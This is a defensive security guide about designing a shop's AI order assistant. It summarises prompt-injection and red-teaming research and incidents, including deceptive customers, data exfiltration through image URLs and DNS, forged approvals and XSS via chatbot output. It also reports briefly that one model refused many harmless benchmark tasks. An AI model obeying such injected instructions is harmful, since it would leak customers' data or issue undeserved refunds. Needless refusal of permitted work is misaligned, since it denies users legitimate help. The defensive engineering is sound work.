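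*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) adapts τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays an airline or shop customer and an agent with tools has to follow a written policy. In the adapted version, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and each conversation can run for up to 30 turns. Several models work together on the attack. One picks out the relevant rules, others plan a false story and decide which facts to leave out, and another talks to the agent. For example, a customer who wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning the type of ticket.

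This worked in 70.0% of attempts against an airline agent running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, while a simulated customer who asked without any strategy succeeded in 42.5%. The researchers also tried three defences in the prompt. The best one repeated the relevant rules to the agent before every answer, but an attacker with four tries still succeeded at least once in more than 80% of cases, on average across five models.

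The shop scenarios tested a much simpler rule, that the agent must verify a customer's identity before doing anything sensitive. GPT-4o broke it in 2.5% of attempts and Qwen2.5 70B in 31.7%. With four tries, these figures rose to 6.7% and 46.7%.

These models are all old now, but in McCauley and colleagues' tests of July 2026, newer models still sometimes followed a user's message against the system prompt. Tests have also become harder. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a generator of test cases in which customers try to trick service agents into making forbidden or mistaken changes, helped by decoy records in the database. Where a test depends on exact amounts and order numbers, the generated cases are designed mainly to mislead the agent about the tool's arguments, so it may choose the right tool but refund the wrong order.

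The web server already tracks who has logged in, so no model is needed to enforce the identity rule that Qwen broke in nearly a third of attempts.

### Designing the order assistant's tools

Tarnbrook's server takes the customer's identity from the login session, and no tool accepts it as an argument. `list_my_orders()` takes no arguments, so even a completely manipulated model can only get the orders of the logged-in customer. If the tool were `list_orders(customer)` instead, the shop would depend on the model to fill in the right customer.

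Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a furniture shop where a customer could get a badly built chatbot to return somebody else's order. They suggest either asking for the customer's credentials when the model tries to act, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session. Tarnbrook should choose the second, since a password typed into the chat would end up in the prompt and the logs.

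The model can pass on a product number and a quantity, and code looks up the price in the price database, adds delivery and applies any discount that the checkout accepts. If a tool took the price from the model, the visitor who got a dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar might have been able to order the car at that price.

The order system checks every permission itself, even if the assistant's server has already done so. Connecting the assistant through one technical account that can change any order would make it a confused deputy, so Tarnbrook passes on the customer's own session instead. The order system then applies the same rules as it does to a click on the website. These checks also cover calls that no model made, such as the forged tool call in the Pydantic AI flaw. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an agent at most its user's permissions, and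 fewer where possible.

Separate tools with separate database accounts handle reading and writing, so nobody can change an order through `get_order`. The advice chat has only reading tools. In the order assistant, the server can withdraw the writing tools from a conversation once third-party text has entered the privileged model's prompt. This follows a principle behind all of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs: once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

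| Tool | The model supplies | The software supplies or checks |
|---|---|---|
| `list_my_orders` | nothing | the customer, from the session |
| `get_price` | product number | the current price |
| `start_return` | order number, item, reason from a list | ownership, return period, earlier returns |
| `change_delivery` | order number, one of the free dates | ownership, whether the date is still free |
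| `issue_credit` | order number, reason from a list | everything else, including the amount |

The first four give a dishonest customer almost nothing new, since any customer can do the same on the website. Starting a return doesn't pay out any money either, because Tarnbrook refunds the price only after the warehouse has scanned the furniture. The credit tool, however, does something customers can't do on the website, and until now an employee decided who got a credit.

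### The credit tool and its worst case

A tool's contract sets out what the caller may send, what the software checks and what happens afterwards. The contract for Tarnbrook's credit tool fits on half a page:

```
issue_credit(order, reason)

From the model     order:  an order number
                   reason: late_delivery, missing_part or minor_damage

From the session   the customer

Amount             set by the shop for each reason, at most €15

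Refuse unless      the order belongs to this customer
                   the customer has paid and the courier has delivered
                   the courier's record confirms any late delivery
                   this order has had no credit before
                   this account has had fewer than two credits in 365 days
                   the shop's credits in the last 24 hours, with this one,
                     come to no more than €600

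Effect             store credit on the customer's own account, and a log entry

If refused         a reason code for the model, and a case for staff
```

If an attacker controls the model completely, the account limit still restricts each account to two €15 credits a year, or €30. With 1,000 accounts, each with two delivered orders, the attacker can draw €30,000 a year. If the account limit is the only limit, the worst-case loss grows with the number of accounts.

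The daily ceiling of €600 limits the loss however many accounts there are. It covers 40 credits a day, so the 2,000 credits in the example would take 50 days. For periods of up to a year, the loss from *A* accounts over *d* days is at most the smaller of €30 × *A* and €600 × *d*. If someone at Tarnbrook reviews the credits weekly, at most €4,200 can be lost before each review. Without that review, the ceiling would allow a loss of €219,000 in a year, though the attacker would need 7,300 accounts to reach it.

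If the account limit reset on 1 January, a customer could get two credits on New Year's Eve and two more the next day. If the ceiling reset at midnight, €1,200 could go through within a few minutes. The contract therefore applies the account limit to the last 365 days and the ceiling to the last 24 hours.

Simultaneous requests are a more serious problem. If an account has had one credit and twenty credit requests for different orders arrive together, the order system may count only one earlier credit for each request and approve them all. The system has to check the limits and record the credit in a single database transaction, so that each check includes the credits granted just before it. It also has to count credits from every channel, because an attacker could use up both limits if the chat and the telephone line had separate ones.

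An attacker can also deliberately use up the day's automatic credit, leaving none for honest customers. Staff then have to handle those customers' cases, which is annoying but much cheaper than having no ceiling. An alert at €300 would give Tarnbrook time to investigate.

The limits don't stop customers from lying. The shop can check the courier's record to see whether a delivery was late, but it has no way to check in the database whether a packet of screws was missing. Tarnbrook accepts that some people will get €15 by lying, as they could from a friendly employee. A shop that can't accept this should leave missing parts off the list of reasons and send those cases to staff.

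The contract also doesn't control what the model writes. A manipulated model could issue €15 but tell the customer it had issued €500, and *Moffatt* suggests that an innocent customer might have a claim to the difference. So Tarnbrook's server writes the confirmation from the tool's result and displays it outside the model's answer.

### Checks missing from real service agents

In August 2025 the security company Zenity presented an attack on a customer service agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, explains that the researchers copied an agent built by the consultancy McKinsey and connected the copy to a test version of Salesforce, a system for managing customer records. They got the copy to reveal its internal knowledge and tools and to hand over complete customer records.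 Microsoft blocked the injection and, according to Zenity's *Pwn the Enterprise*, paid an $8,000 bounty.

Microsoft's fix stopped one injection, but the design lacked a check to prevent the agent from reading every customer's record while talking to an unknown user. With a tool like `list_my_orders()`, the same attack would have exposed at most the attacker's own orders.

Zenity also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell reports that Zenity warned these remain open to similar attacks, but in its own account Zenity gives the figure only as the number of agents it found. Zenity sells protection for such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

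*Pwn the Enterprise* describes a related attack on Einstein, Salesforce's assistant for employees. An outsider submitted cases containing instructions through a public web form. When a sales representative later asked about open cases, the assistant changed the e-mail addresses of all the company's contacts to the attacker's. Nothing limited how many records one request could change, and nobody asked the contacts to confirm the change. If Tarnbrook gives its support staff an assistant, a tool that changes one address and sends a confirmation request to the old one would prevent both problems.

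*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes more such gaps, which De Ceukelaire had presented at the DEF CON security conference. Both write for Intigriti, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws. The research earned more than $50,000 in rewards within a few weekends. Outsiders can't check the details because the write-up doesn't name the companies affected. However, the flaws are easy to understand, and most have little to do with language models.

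#### Unverified senders

Some agents answer e-mail and identify customers by the sender's address. In the simplest case, the software never checked whether the address was genuine, so an attacker could write in the victim's name and receive a copy of the reply. In another case, a message listed two senders. The mail check examined one of them, and the agent looked up the account of the other.

A genuine sender address doesn't prove that the customer wrote the instruction either. If a customer has an out-of-office reply turned on, an attacker can send them a message that seems to come from the shop, with an instruction in the subject line. The reply then sends that subject line to the shop's agent from the customer's real address. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also found that guessable case numbers let an attacker add text to strangers' support cases. At Tarnbrook, an e-mail should therefore only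 be able to open a case, and anything involving an order or money should wait until the customer has logged in.

#### Addresses that two programs read differently

The standard for e-mail addresses allows comments in brackets, which mail servers ignore. In one attack, a customer logged in under their own name with an address that had another person's address in the comment. The agent copied the whole address, including the comment, into a request to the account system. The account system treated the comment as a second address and returned the other person's profile.

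The same ambiguity defeated a limit on guessing verification codes. The counter treated two spellings of one address as two people, which gave the attacker three more attempts. On telephone lines, an attacker could sometimes get more attempts by calling again. Tarnbrook can avoid all of this by converting the address to an account number once, at login, and using only that number afterwards. It should count failed attempts per account across all channels.

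Software can mishandle discount numbers in a similar way. One company's software used the discount number as part of a file path. An attacker uploaded a file as a profile picture and got the agent to open it in place of the real offer. The software should have looked up the number in the table of current offers and refused any number not listed there.

#### Quoted text taken for approval

E-mail replies usually quote earlier messages. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a support system that split these quotes into separate messages and showed each under its supposed author's name. An attacker could make up a whole conversation, including an approval from the support team, and the agent would treat it as permission for a $4,200 refund. This resembles the forged chat history described earlier, except that here the shop's own software attributed the attacker's text to a colleague.

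At Tarnbrook, an approval is an entry in the order system that a logged-in employee makes for one named action, so no wording in a message can count as approval. The credit tool checks for this entry when an amount exceeds the automatic limit.

### Four ways to settle the actions in advance

Tool contracts limit the damage from any single call. The shop can also restrict how the model chooses its calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe four patterns for this, besides the map-reduce and dual-model designs from the previous section. The patterns differ most in how well they work when the customer is the attacker.

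| Pattern | Shop task | Hostile third-party text | Hostile customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | order status, password reset, starting a return | never reaches the model | can choose only listed actions |
| Plan-then-execute | a known sequence of steps, one of which reads outside text | can't add actions, may distort values and answers | no protection |
| Code-then-execute | requests with conditions, or values from documents | can't add actions, and code can check values | little protection |
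| Context-minimisation | price quotes, questions about policy | depends on what the answering step reads | can't steer the wording of the answer directly |

#### Action-selector

In this pattern, the model only translates the customer's sentence into one of a dozen or so actions. Code runs the action and shows the customer the result, which the model never sees. If someone writes "my sideboard still isn't here", the model chooses `show_delivery_status` and the page displays the courier's record. A hostile remark by the courier might appear on the screen, but it can't affect what the model does.

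A hostile customer can make the model choose any action on the list, so every action has to be safe for any customer to trigger. If `issue_credit` is on the list, its contract still has to make it safe.

A variant compares the customer's message with a list of expected requests and runs the closest match if it is similar enough. This is stricter, but it blocks legitimate requests that the list doesn't cover. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer it to a filter that only checks whether a message is about furniture. Such a filter accepts or rejects the whole message, so a customer can get an unrelated request through by attaching it to a question about sofas.

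#### Plan-then-execute

A customer may ask what the courier wrote and also want the delivery moved to Friday. Before the model reads any outside text, it commits to two calls, one to get the courier's remark for this order and one to change the delivery to Friday. The remark can't add a third call that issues a credit, but it could still distort the model's answer, which the model writes using the remark.

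An action's arguments need as much care as the action itself. If the plan leaves the delivery date open until the model has read the courier's remark, the remark can influence the date. The plan should fix every argument it can and take the rest from the order system.

The pattern does nothing against a dishonest customer, because the plan comes from the customer's own message.

#### Code-then-execute and CaMeL

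CaMeL, the successor to Willison's dual-model pattern, replaces the list of steps with a program. Suppose a repair firm has e-mailed a date for collecting a damaged sideboard, and the customer asks the order assistant to book it if the date is free. The privileged model writes something like this:

```
mail = find_email(order, sender = "repair firm")
date = quarantined_model(mail, "Which collection date?", type = Date)

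if date_is_free(date):
    book_collection(order, date)
```

The privileged model receives only the customer's request and the tool descriptions, not the e-mail. A special interpreter runs the program and records the origin of each value, such as that `date` came from the e-mail. Before each tool call, it can apply a rule to the arguments, for example that a collection address must come from the customer's account. An instruction in the e-mail can produce the wrong date and influence whether the program books a collection, but it can't add a step to the program. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

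The protection can disappear when agents pass work to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each using CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent inserted the summary into its written instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole text as a request from its user. The messaging agent therefore trusted an instruction hidden in the database and also e-mailed the data to an outsider.

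Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains a value from a tool. The researchers tested it on 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks, and with 949 attacks per model and setting. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Four of the models completed these shares of the tasks when nobody attacked them:

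| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused 52 of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark. On the other 45 tasks, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version of CaMeL. In a second benchmark, on industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score from 87.5% to 79.5% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%. The drop in scores tends to shrink as models improve, but it hasn't disappeared.

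Most failures occurred because the model had to write its program before seeing any data. If the sideboard turns out to have two collection dates, an ordinary agent can ask the customer which one suits, but a CaMeL program can ask only if the model anticipated this. The model also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both benchmarks.

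The security results also warrant some caution. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed. They also ran CaMeL without rules for arguments, so the tests don't show how much such rules would reduce its usefulness. The interpreter can miss some indirect influences, for example when an untrusted value determines whether the program changes another value.

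*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against attacks that a model rewrote after each failure. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models tested. Two other defences reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points. Progent limits tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if its value can be traced back to the user. With either defence, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time in any group of tasks in the main tests. Several of the researchers also built ROPE, so an independent comparison would be useful.

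Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user had specified the action and all its details, and 87.5% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text. The same pattern appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. So if a Tarnbrook customer writes "do what the repair firm's e-mail says", the order assistant should list possible actions and let the customer choose.

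A shop with a dozen fixed actions probably doesn't need all of CaMeL. Tarnbrook's developers can write the collection program above themselves, once, and let the model choose it like any other action. CaMeL makes more sense if customers' requests vary too much for that. It offers little protection against a dishonest customer, because the program does what that customer asks. Only the rules for arguments could block such a request, and a tool contract does the same job.

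#### Context-minimisation

This pattern removes the customer's words before a model writes the answer. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to talk it into a large discount. A first model call turns the message into a database query for current offers. A second call receives the query and the offers, but not the message, and writes the quote.

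This design would have stopped the customer who spent an hour talking a British shop's chatbot into an 80% discount, because the call that wrote the offer would have received none of that conversation. The design suits Tarnbrook's price quotes and its answers to questions about returns and delivery. The answers may sound stiff, since the second call can't adapt to the customer's wording.

As with a quarantined model's output, the query may contain only numbers and choices from a fixed list, because a free-text note could carry the customer's instruction to the second call. The customer still determines which query the first call makes, so the database must apply the customer's permissions as usual.

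### What people see before they approve

Some decisions exceed the automatic limits and need an employee, such as whether to give €90 to a customer whose €900 sideboard arrived badly scratched. If the order assistant writes a summary for that employee, the attacker's text can influence it. The summary might include a convincing sentence like "The customer has been very patient and our policy clearly allows this".

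The employee should see the action itself, assembled by code from the order system:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | store credit of €90 | requested tool call |
| Order | oak sideboard, €900, delivered 24 November | order system |
| Credits in the last 365 days | one, €15 | order system |
| Reason | minor damage | choice from the fixed list |
| Evidence | two photos | uploaded by the customer |

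The customer's own words can appear below this as plain text, under the customer's name. The model's opinion isn't necessary, but if Tarnbrook wants to show it, it belongs below the facts, labeled as model output.

The approval applies only to these values. If the amount or the order number changes, the order system discards the approval and asks again. Otherwise an attacker could get an employee to approve €9 and then have the model request €90. The employee approves by pressing the button in the order system, where they have logged in. A reply to an e-mail doesn't count as approval.

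Customers can confirm some actions themselves. If an indirect injection makes the order assistant try to cancel an innocent customer's order, that customer will notice. Before a cancellation or change of address, the server therefore shows a box with the order number, the item and the change, and waits for the customer to click. The model can't press the button or write the text in the box. Confirming takes a few seconds on a screen, but would be harder by voice because the customer would have to remember each detail while listening.

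Approval alone is not enough, because tired, hurried or misinformed people also approve harmful actions. Tarnbrook therefore limits what an employee can approve to €100 per order and €1,000 a day, and anything above that needs a second employee. The shop should also keep the number of approval requests low. Staff would soon click without reading if they had to confirm all 40 of the small credits that the daily ceiling allows, so the contract handles those and staff see only the exceptions.

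## Separating the services and restricting outbound access

Tool contracts and approvals limit what the order assistant can do with orders and money, but a manipulated model can also leak data without calling a tool. When a customer asks about a delivery, Tarnbrook's software puts the customer's name, home address and order into the prompt. The model can copy any of this into its answer, and some answers cause a computer to send a request to a stranger's server.

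### How data leaves with an answer

Images are the most convenient route for an attacker because the customer doesn't have to do anything. Suppose a courier's remark on an order contains an instruction for the model:

1. The server adds the remark to a prompt that also contains the customer's home address.
2. The model follows the instruction and ends its answer with an image. The image's web address points to the attacker's server and has the home address attached to it.
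3. The chat page converts the answer, including the image, into HTML, the language of web pages.
4. The browser finds an image on the page and requests it immediately, as it would a product photo.
5. The attacker's server logs the request, and the home address with it. It can return a transparent image one pixel wide, so the customer sees only an ordinary answer about the delivery.

The leak was possible because no rule limited which servers the chat page could load images from. The model itself needed no internet access. Xictron, a company that builds AI features for online shops, points out that the shop may have to report such a leak under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

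A link can carry the same data, but usually someone has to click it. Some messaging programs open links automatically to show a preview, so a customer who forwards the answer to a friend may trigger the request without anyone clicking the link.

If the model has a tool for fetching web pages, it can put the home address into the URL it requests, and Tarnbrook's server then sends the data out. A search tool can leak the address in the same way, because the search terms leave the shop. Neither request goes through the customer's browser, so no setting on the chat page can block it.

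E-mail can carry far more data at once. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes two demonstrations by the company Capsule Security. In the first, on Salesforce's AI agent-building platform Agentforce, the attacker wrote instructions into a public sales enquiry form. When an employee asked the agent to look at the enquiry, it e-mailed customer records to an outsider, and nothing limited it to a single record. The second worked similarly on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where data leaked even though a safety mechanism had flagged the behaviour as suspicious. Microsoft has since fixed that flaw. At Tarnbrook, the equivalent would be a tool that e-mails customers a transcript of their chat and lets the model fill in the recipient.

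### Code that ran on a support agent's computer

The leak at Lenovo went through its staff's browsers. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that researchers asked the GPT-4-based chatbot for a laptop's specifications and told it to answer in HTML. The answer was to include an image that didn't exist, with code for the browser to run when the image failed to load. The code sent the browser's cookies to the researchers' server.

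Lenovo's server stored this answer in the conversation history. The researchers then asked to speak to a human, and when a support agent opened the conversation, the code ran again in the agent's browser. An attacker who has the agent's session cookie can enter the support system without a password. Cybernews warns that this could expose other customers' current chats, and possibly past ones. The researchers did not try to run commands on Lenovo's systems, and Lenovo fixed the flaw after they reported it.

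This is cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack web developers have long known. They normally prevent it by treating everything a visitor types as untrusted before displaying it. Lenovo's software didn't treat the chatbot's answers that way, perhaps because they came from the company's own system.

The case also affects the ranking of Tarnbrook's inventory. The order assistant's chat box got a 1 for reach because a customer's messages affect only that customer. That score is correct only if the staff console, the log viewer and any other page where staff read conversations display them as plain text.

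### Four services for the order assistant

Tarnbrook splits the order assistant into four services, which run as separate programs under separate accounts. The prompt assembler receives the customer's message and builds the input. The model caller sends that input to the provider and returns the output. The assembler then forwards tool calls to the action service, along with the customer's session, and forwards answers to the answer renderer, which prepares them for display.

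| Service | Data it handles | Credentials | Permitted connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembler | conversations, shop documents, stored product values | access to the conversation and document databases, the customer's session | those two databases and the other three services |
| Model caller | one input and one output at a time | the key to the provider's account | the provider's server |
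| Action service | whatever the current customer may see | the customer's session, the account for sending e-mail | order system, courier, mail service |
| Answer renderer | the answer and a list of permitted links | none | none, apart from replying to the assembler |

If Tarnbrook signed its chat histories instead of storing them, the assembler would also hold the signing key. The advice chat has its own copy of all four services, and its action service can reach the product database but not the order system.

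A model can't read a server's memory or passwords by itself, but an attacker who controls its output can exploit faults in the code that handles it. One example is the discount tool described earlier, which used a number from the model as part of a file path. If that tool runs in the same program as everything else, the attacker might get it to open the file with the database password. The split limits what such a fault can expose:

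| What the attacker wants | In one combined process | With four services |
|---|---|---|
| The current customer's data | can leave through images, links, web requests and e-mail | the model can show it only to that customer |
| Another customer's orders | a faulty tool may reveal the shared database password | no service has such a password, and the order system checks the session |
| The key to the provider's account | a faulty tool may reveal it | only the model caller has it, and that service runs no tools |
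| Pages on the internal network | a tool for fetching web pages can open them | the firewall blocks the connection |
| Code running in a staff browser | works if the console displays answers as HTML | the renderer turns the code into visible text |
| An undeserved credit | depends on the tool contract | depends on the tool contract |

The last row is the same in both columns because an attacker who misuses a working tool doesn't need to exploit a fault. Separate accounts can't replace the permission checks inside the action service. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

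The assembler and the action service are still valuable targets. The assembler can read every customer's conversation, so it should do as little as possible with the model's output beyond forwarding it. A fault in one of the action service's tools could expose the mail account or the sessions of customers using the assistant at that moment. This is much less than the whole order database, but the tools should still be few and simple.

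Running four programs is more work than running one, although they can share a machine if each has its own user account and firewall rules. The extra steps take milliseconds, while a typical model call takes seconds. A shop that uses a plugin usually can't separate the services, because the plugin's maker decides how its server works. The shop can still decide which data to give the plugin, and the safest choice is often a plugin that answers questions about products and has no access to orders.

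### Limiting where the servers can connect

Tarnbrook's firewall blocks all direct connections from the four services to the internet. Services that need to reach an outside system use a proxy, a program that passes on a request only if its destination is on an allow-list. The model caller may reach only the provider, and the action service only the courier and the mail service.

Each service needs its own allow-list. With a shared one, a faulty tool in the action service could send customer data to the model provider's server under an attacker's account, and the proxy would allow the request because that server is on the list. Most web connections are encrypted, so a proxy can normally read the server's name but not the contents of the request. It therefore can't tell whether a request to a permitted server contains stolen data.

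Data can also leave before a connection exists, because a computer first has to look up the server's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data could leak this way from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. That environment couldn't connect to outside servers, but it could still look up names. An attacker could encode parts of a conversation in the names of subdomains, and the lookup delivered them to the server responsible for the attacker's domain. A single malicious prompt was enough to start this, and the user saw no warning. OpenAI finished fixing the flaw on 20 February 2026. At Tarnbrook, only the proxy can look up outside names, and only after checking them against the allow-list.

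The forum pages that the advice chat reads are a harder case because any member can write there. Suppose the allow-list lets the model request any page on the forum, and the forum shows how often each thread has been viewed. An attacker could create ten threads, one for each digit, have the model open the thread for the digit it is leaking, and read that digit from the view counts. Repeating this for each digit would be slow, but it would work for a postcode.

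Tarnbrook can avoid the problem by copying useful forum pages every night and letting the advice chat read only the copies. No request then leaves the shop while a customer is chatting. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people with sensitive data, works similarly. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that browsing in this mode uses only stored pages, and that the mode also turns off images in answers and several other features that connect to the outside. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode in 2026 and that OpenAI closed it on 18 September.

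A stored page can still contain an injection. It can't send a customer's data anywhere, but it can make the answer wrong.

### Limiting what the browser loads

The proxy has no effect on the image route, because that request comes from the customer's browser. A website can restrict its visitors' browsers with a content security policy, a line that the server sends with each page. For Tarnbrook's chat page, it could be:

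`Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'none'; script-src 'self'; style-src 'self'; img-src 'self'; connect-src 'self'; form-action 'self'`

Here `'self'` means the server that the page came from. The browser loads images, scripts and styles only from that server, and sends forms and background requests only to it. It also refuses to run code written directly into the page's HTML, like the code used in the attack on Lenovo.

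A policy this strict rarely suits a whole shop, since product pages often load advertising, analytics and payment services from other companies. Tarnbrook therefore puts the chat in a frame, a separate page displayed inside the product page, and gives the frame its own policy. Many plugins also display their chat in a frame, but if the frame comes from the plugin company's server, the shop's policy doesn't apply inside it, so an auditor should check the frame's policy.

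#### A permitted domain for five dollars

Salesforce's content security policy for Agentforce contained an outdated entry. The security company Noma found the flaw and named it ForcedLeak, and its report is reproduced in full in a forum post by Nytro (2025), *ForcedLeak*. The description field in Salesforce's public form for sales enquiries accepted 42,000 characters, and Noma's researchers wrote instructions into it. When an employee later asked the agent to read the enquiry and draft a reply, the agent also looked up the e-mail addresses of other potential customers and put them into the web address of an image.

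The policy failed to stop the browser from requesting that image because it permitted every address under my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers bought the domain for $5 and received the data on their own server. The policy also permitted every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage and log the requests to it, so an attacker may not have needed the expired domain.

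Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that Salesforce first corrected the policy and then added a check on the links its agents produce. Since 8 September 2025, administrators have had to list every outside domain their agents use, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

Tarnbrook can keep its own lists short and record an owner, a purpose and an expiry date for each entry. Entries should name exact servers, such as `photos.tarnbrook.example`, because a wildcard also permits servers added later. When Tarnbrook stops using a service, whoever cancels the contract should also delete the entry.

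#### A permitted server that passes data on

An allow-list can also fail even when every domain on it belongs to the right company. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's e-mails and files. The attacker sent an employee a link that opened Copilot's search with an instruction already filled in, much like the ready-made search links in Tarnbrook's inventory. A single click made Copilot find an e-mail and put its subject line, which might contain a security code, into an image address.

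Microsoft's policy blocked images from unknown servers but permitted Bing, its own search engine. Bing's search-by-image function fetches the picture from any web address it receives. The employee's browser sent a permitted request to Bing, and Bing's server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the subject line. The browser's policy could not block that second request. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

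Shops can have the same weakness if their software for resizing product photos accepts a photo's web address in the request. If this software runs on Tarnbrook's own server, `'self'` permits it, and an attacker can use it as a relay. The resizer should accept only the ID numbers of photos already in Tarnbrook's database. Redirects also need a check, because a link to a Tarnbrook page looks harmless to customers even if the page forwards visitors to any address.

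### Rendering answers safely

A content security policy doesn't block ordinary links, and it doesn't apply when an e-mail program or a mobile app displays the answer. The answer renderer therefore has to produce safe output itself. It first escapes the model's text by replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML. For example, it replaces `<` with `&lt;`, so the browser displays the character instead of treating it as the start of an HTML element. In the attack on Lenovo, escaping would have made the support agent's console display the injected HTML as text.

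Escaping HTML isn't enough if the page then converts Markdown, a simple notation that models often use for bold type, lists, links and images. An image in Markdown contains no `<`, so escaping leaves it unchanged and the converter turns it into a real image. Tarnbrook's renderer converts only paragraphs, lists and bold type. If an answer needs a product photo, the model supplies the product number, and the renderer inserts the photo from the shop's database.

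The renderer must process all text before it reaches the browser. Many chat pages show the answer while the model is still writing it. Varonis found that Microsoft's Copilot did this but converted dangerous HTML into harmless text only once the answer was complete. By then, the browser had already displayed the image and sent the request. Tarnbrook's renderer holds back each piece of text until it has processed it, which delays the display by a fraction of a second. The staff console uses the same renderer when it opens a stored conversation.

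The session cookie needs its own protection in case the renderer has a fault. Tarnbrook can mark it as `HttpOnly`, which prevents code on the page from reading it. This reduces the damage, but an attacker's code could still click buttons in the console while the agent has it open.

#### Links from a list

Glean, a company that sells AI search for workplaces, offers its customers a filter for links in answers. The filter keeps links that come from a trusted tool or the user, or that lead to a trusted domain. It can remove all others, including links the model made up. This suits a company whose employees ask about thousands of documents.

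These rules leave gaps when applied to a shop. Tarnbrook's order system is a trusted tool, but the records it returns include remarks written by couriers. A customer who pastes in a "measuring guide" from the web has also technically supplied every link in it.

Tarnbrook's chat needs to link to only a few dozen pages besides the products, so the model writes a code such as `{page: returns}` or `{product: 2207}` instead of a web address. The renderer replaces the code with a link that Tarnbrook's software builds, and deletes any web address the model writes anyway. The model may choose the wrong page, but it can't attach data to the link or send the customer to another site.

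This doesn't stop phishing completely. The model can still write a telephone number, or spell a web address in words, and a customer may use it. The renderer can remove telephone numbers other than Tarnbrook's own, but no list covers every way of describing where to send money.

#### E-mails without the model's words

Salesforce acknowledged the injection in Capsule's e-mail attack but called the exfiltration route "configuration-specific", because administrators could have required an employee to approve each e-mail. Capsule replied that such approvals undermine the purpose of an autonomous agent. According to Claw Times, Salesforce later said it had fixed the issue and made human confirmation the default for e-mail actions.

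A shop can usually leave the recipient's address out of a tool's arguments, because it already knows where its e-mails should go. Tarnbrook's `send_transcript` tool takes no arguments. The action service reads the address from the customer's account and sends a message that Tarnbrook's staff wrote in advance, with a link to the conversation. The customer logs in to read the conversation, which the page displays through the same renderer. The model has no tool for changing the address in the account, because an attacker could use one to change the address and then request the transcript.

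Sending the transcript itself would be more convenient, but it would put the model's text into a mail program that Tarnbrook doesn't control. If the shop does this anyway, it should send plain text without HTML. A phishing message could still arrive from the company's own address, which is the risk Heaton described.

### Tools that run on the provider's servers

Several model providers offer web search or code execution as part of their service. If Tarnbrook turns on one of these tools, the provider's servers run it and send any requests to the internet. Only the connection to the provider passes through Tarnbrook's proxy, which has to permit it anyway. The firewall therefore can't block a search, and its logs don't show the search terms.

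The DNS leak that Check Point found took place inside OpenAI's network, where no customer's firewall could have detected it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* describes another flaw, which the security company Radware found in 2025. Attackers could have used ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to take data from Gmail accounts. Pascal Geenens of Radware said that a company with a compromised account "wouldn't even know information was leaving". Radware saw no sign of a real attack, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Both cases involved ChatGPT itself rather than a shop's feature built on a rented model, but a shop can see equally little of what happens on the provider's servers.

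Each request from the model caller lists the tools the model may use, so an auditor can find these tools there. The order assistant's list should contain only tools that Tarnbrook's own action service runs. The model caller can enforce this by rejecting any other entry, so a developer can't add web search by accident.

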